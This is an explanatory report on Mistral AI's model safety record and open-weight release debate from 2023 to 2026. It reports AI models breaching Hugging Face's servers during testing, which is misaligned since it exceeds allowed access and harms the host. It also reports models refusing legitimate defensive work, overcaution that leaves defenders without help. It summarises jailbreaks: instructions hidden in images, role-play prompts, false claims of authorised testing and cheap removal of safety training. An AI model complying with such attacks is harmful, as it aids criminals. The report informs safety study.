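In August 2026 Mistral also released Shieldstral, a moderation classifier. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it handles both text and images and has three billion parameters, open weights and the same Apache 2.0 licence as Mistral 7B. Developers write their rules in plain language and can change them without retraining the classifier. It runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, so someone running a Mistral model on their own machine can add moderation, which is optional, without sending any text to the company.

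### Independent safety tests

Adding a separate filter improved two Mistral models' grades on the *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The benchmark compares each system with a reference based on the two safest small open-weight models. Mistral Large 24.11 and Ministral 8B both received "Fair" on their own, which means they gave more than 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. With a filter on their outputs, both received "Good", which means between half and 1.5 times as many. On the French version, Mistral Large with the filter received "Very Good".

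These results support Mensch's claim that developers can make a permissive model safer with external safeguards. But in the English test, Llama 3.1 8B received "Good" and Gemma 2 9B "Very Good" without an added filter. The benchmark uses single, artificial prompts, so the grades don't cover long conversations or determined attackers.

In May 2025, Enkrypt AI published a more critical report. It tested two Mistral models that accept images, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, using harmful instructions hidden in image files. In *Read the latest press release on the multimodal AI red teaming safety* (2025), the company says the Pixtral models were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

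Enkrypt sells AI safety products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its announcement also gives ratios without the underlying rates, so "60 times" could mean failing 60% of the time compared with 1%, or 6% compared with 0.1%. *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (Davies, 2025) still quotes serious examples. Both models answered a request for help with grooming a child, while presenting the answer as prevention advice.

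Mistral told Davies that it had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. It also said it was working with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on testing for such failures. Thorn said it was not currently doing this kind of testing with Mistral, though the two were in discussions. Enkrypt had used Pixtral 12B through Mistral and Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service, so the failures did not come from downloaded copies run without safeguards.

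Sablayrolles contributed to *Pixtral 12B* (2024), which covers the model's design and its performance on images and text but has no section on safety. Like Mistral's first two reports, the paper doesn't describe who did what.

Pixtral 12B is built on Mistral Nemo, a text model that also did badly in *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a later comparison of five open-weight models. Mistral Nemo complied with harmful requests most often, including in all 60 interactions in the surveillance category. It was also the smallest of the five, but the paper cautions against blaming size alone because the models differ in their training data and methods.

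Mistral 7B remains available, and researchers still test it. It complied with 91% of harmful prompts in the baseline condition of *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026). Vidgen and colleagues found a rate of 49% in 2023, but they used different prompts, so the difference doesn't mean the model has become less safe.

Mistral's newest models refuse harmful requests more often by default. *Hannibal Mistral*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, tested models on 30 harmful prompts from a public benchmark. Ministral 8B, from December 2025, refused 77% of them, while Mistral Small and Mistral Medium 3.5, from March and May 2026, refused 93 to 97%. Similar models from other developers refused at about the same rate as these two newer models, whose lead over Ministral 8B was only five or six refusals. When a request involved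 role-play, the new models complied much more often, while most of the comparison models barely changed.

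## The dispute over Mistral's open-weight releases, 2023 to 2026

On 27 September 2023, Mistral released its first model by posting a download link on Twitter without explanation. It released Mixtral the same way on 8 December, three days before the launch post. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been released this way. Mistral presents this as a guarantee for users, while critics see it as the main danger. Sablayrolles is not known to have taken a public position on the dispute.

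### Arguments for and against releasing the weights

Mistral gave its reasons in a post on its website, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). It called development with an outside community "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". Researchers can examine a downloaded model more closely than one they can only query over the internet, for instance by recording which experts its router chooses. But Mistral's secrecy about its training data limits what they can find out.

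Mistral also promised "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly". A start-up can build on Apache 2.0 weights without paying Mistral or asking permission. It can adapt the model, keep its customers' data on its own machines, and keep using the model if Mistral raises its prices. Fraudsters can use the weights just as freely, and Mistral cannot see what they do or cut off their access.

Mensch's view that application builders are responsible for safety is reasonable when the builder is a bank or a school, which has customers and legal duties, but a scammer who builds an application has no reason to add safeguards.

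Training refusals into the model would not have solved this problem. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from Llama 2 13B Chat for less than $200.

Some critics objected only to releasing much stronger models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release because a release cannot be undone. They suggested that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as by giving outside auditors access.

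### The AI Act negotiations

Mistral was by then also trying to influence the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted for rules that would have imposed duties on developers of all foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks), including open ones.

In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Mensch argued publicly that the Act was a product-safety law and should regulate applications, not the models they were built on. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, had warned that the Act could kill the company.

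Critics objected to O's role because he had recently overseen the same policy area in government. They also argued that Mistral's position would leave application developers responsible for flaws they could not fix. A small company that buys access to a model can't inspect its training data or retrain it. Open weights partly address this objection because they allow further training, but the French, German and Italian proposal also covered closed models.

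Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act on the night of 8 December, the day Mistral posted the Mixtral link. The law includes binding rules for general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, so Mistral and the French government did not get everything they wanted. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency commitments don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence that meets the law's conditions, but the copyright commitments do. Models with "systemic risk" lose this exemption, and their developers must also assess and reduce serious risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this category currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

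Neither of Mistral's first two models could have come close to the threshold. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, Mistral 7B would have needed about 230 trillion training tokens to reach it, and Mixtral about 130 trillion. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens.

### Mistral Large and the Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, Mistral launched its new flagship, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It sold access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft also invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round.

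Some of the AI Act's negotiators felt misled. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, said European regulators had been played. In her view, the talk of protecting European champions had been a front for lobbying by large American companies.

Mensch replied on Twitter that Mistral was still committed to open-weight models and asked for patience because the company had only about 1,500 high-end GPUs, the processors used to train models. The investment was small, about 3% of what Mistral had raised by the end of 2023. The UK's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

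Mistral had not hidden its plans to sell closed models. Its *Changelog* dates Mistral Medium, which the company offered only through its API, to December 2023. The exemption for open models did not help Mistral Large, whose weights were not public, but the lighter rules that Mistral had wanted for all foundation models would have. The charge that Mistral used openness as a lobbying argument is therefore partly fair, though it doesn't show that the company's commitment to open weights was insincere.

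Mistral went on to publish more weights, but its licences varied:

| Release | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Weights not published |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2024 | Codestral | Research and testing only |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Research use; commercial use needs a separate licence |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Weights not published |
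| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT licence |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Modified MIT licence; companies that sell access to models need a separate licence |

For most of 2024 and 2025, Mistral gave away smaller models and charged for commercial use of its best ones. Mistral Large 3 was an exception, a flagship that anyone could use commercially. The restriction on Mistral Large 4 mainly targets cloud companies that would otherwise compete with Mistral's own API.

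### Marginal risk

The arguments in 2023 were mostly about open weights in general. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open-weight releases by their marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow.

In their method, an analyst first specifies a threat, including who the attackers are and what they would do. The analyst then estimates how serious the threat is without open models and how well existing defences work. Only then does the analyst consider the evidence that open models make things worse. Finally, the analyst asks how easily people could defend against the added risk and states the assumptions behind the answer.

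Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They saw clear evidence of added risk from open image generators, which people used to make fake sexual images of real people. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk to be low at the time.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar view in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The NTIA used a definition of dual-use foundation models that requires at least tens of billions of parameters, so Mistral 7B was too small to qualify.

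By this test, Mistral 7B probably added little risk. It gave instructions for violent crimes, but two months earlier Meta had released the Llama 2 base models, which had no safety tuning, and the largest had ten times as many parameters. Much of the same information was available through search engines. Because Mistral 7B was better than other models of its size, it may have made scams and spam slightly cheaper to produce.

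Criminals did later use Mistral's models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two tools sold under the name WormGPT, which helped users write phishing messages and malicious code. One ran on Mixtral. The other used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, through its API, so criminals also had an option that didn't require downloading a model's weights.

More recent evidence from hacking supports the same conclusion. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the attacks were part of an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The article argues that the hacker could now get the same results from an open model such as Qwen 3.6, whose guardrails are weak and easy to remove. If the guardrails on closed models stop so little, losing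 them adds less risk than it seems. Still, the provider of a closed model can study the logs and close an account.

### Mistral's safety commitments

In May 2024 Mistral and 15 other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to state which risks the company would consider intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies were to publish these thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

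Mistral missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, listed it in February 2025 among those that had not fully kept their promises. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, later listed frameworks from twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR put Mistral among six companies that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework. It is unclear whether Mistral has published one since.

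In July 2025, the EU published its code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. A week earlier, Mensch had joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Mistral nevertheless signed the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but only for models with systemic risk. Mistral Large 4, trained on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs, is probably one of them. If each GPU sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a plausible rate for these chips, the cluster would pass the 10²⁵ threshold in about a month. Developers send their risk reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so Mistral may have assessed more than the public can see.

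The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had seven experts grade nine companies for its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index (Krishan, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). Outside reviewers can mostly judge only what a company publishes. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek each received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+ (TIC's en la Web, *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+*, 2026). Meta, which has also released open-weight models, received a D+, so open weights alone don't explain Mistral's grade.

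Mensch has not become more sympathetic to these concerns. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the US debate about AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

### Mistral Large 4

A week later, on 6 October, Mistral previewed the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 through its API. Mistral already called it open-weight, but its documentation listed the weights and the licence as "coming soon", as Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out. Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

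Mistral's main argument for the release was cyber-defence. Defenders often have to reproduce a vulnerability to prove that it is real, and closed models may refuse to help because the work resembles an attack. Mistral reported that the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused.

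Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, replied that the result measures a model's willingness to do the task as well as its skill. He accepted that defenders need models that will do this work. But an attacker can ask for the same help.

An incident in July 2026 supports Mistral's argument. OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, but it also shows that they already had a suitable model before Mistral Large 4.

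Mistral also argued for sovereignty, meaning that European organisations should not depend on foreign providers. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, now Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". Critics object to this because attackers cannot be cut off either.

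The guarantee is also less useful to organisations without their own servers. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Mistral Large 4* that the standard version needs eight high-end GPUs, so most teams would have to use a hosting company. Any company that sells hosted access to the model needs a licence from Mistral. This condition may also disqualify Mistral from the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial terms for particular uses. If the model counts as a systemic risk, the exemption does not apply anyway.

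#### How much risk it adds

Several Chinese open models already had similar cybersecurity capabilities. Mistral Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether models can find, reproduce and patch vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56%, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. An attacker who can download DeepSeek's model therefore gains little from Mistral's. Stock told Nolan that Mistral Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

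The comparison with closed models is less reassuring. Closed models are far more capable overall, but if they refuse to reproduce a vulnerability and Mistral Large 4 complies, an attacker gains something from open-weight models as a group. The marginal-risk test can miss this when analysts apply it to one release at a time, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of releases can therefore add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little.

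#### Safety testing

Before publishing the weights, Mistral had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities test the model in realistic conditions. They used a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, which is not part of the public release. Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) also mentions testing with governments and corporate users, but describes it as a way to improve the model's performance.

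Mistral reported that the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public tests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all Chinese open models. Mistral's model still answered about one request in thirty, and an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again.

As Maier points out, none of these figures shows how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes the safety training away. A developer can test this before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added only slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. This experiment measures marginal risk much more directly than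 a refusal rate does.

Mistral itself warned that Mistral Large 4 could help with real attacks. Accounts differ on what it saw during the preview. Maier writes that Mistral observed some misuse, while Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, reports that the model refused attempts to attack live targets. Mistral plans to tighten the safeguards over the following months. Cornelißen notes that people who run the weights themselves will get these changes only if they install a newer version.
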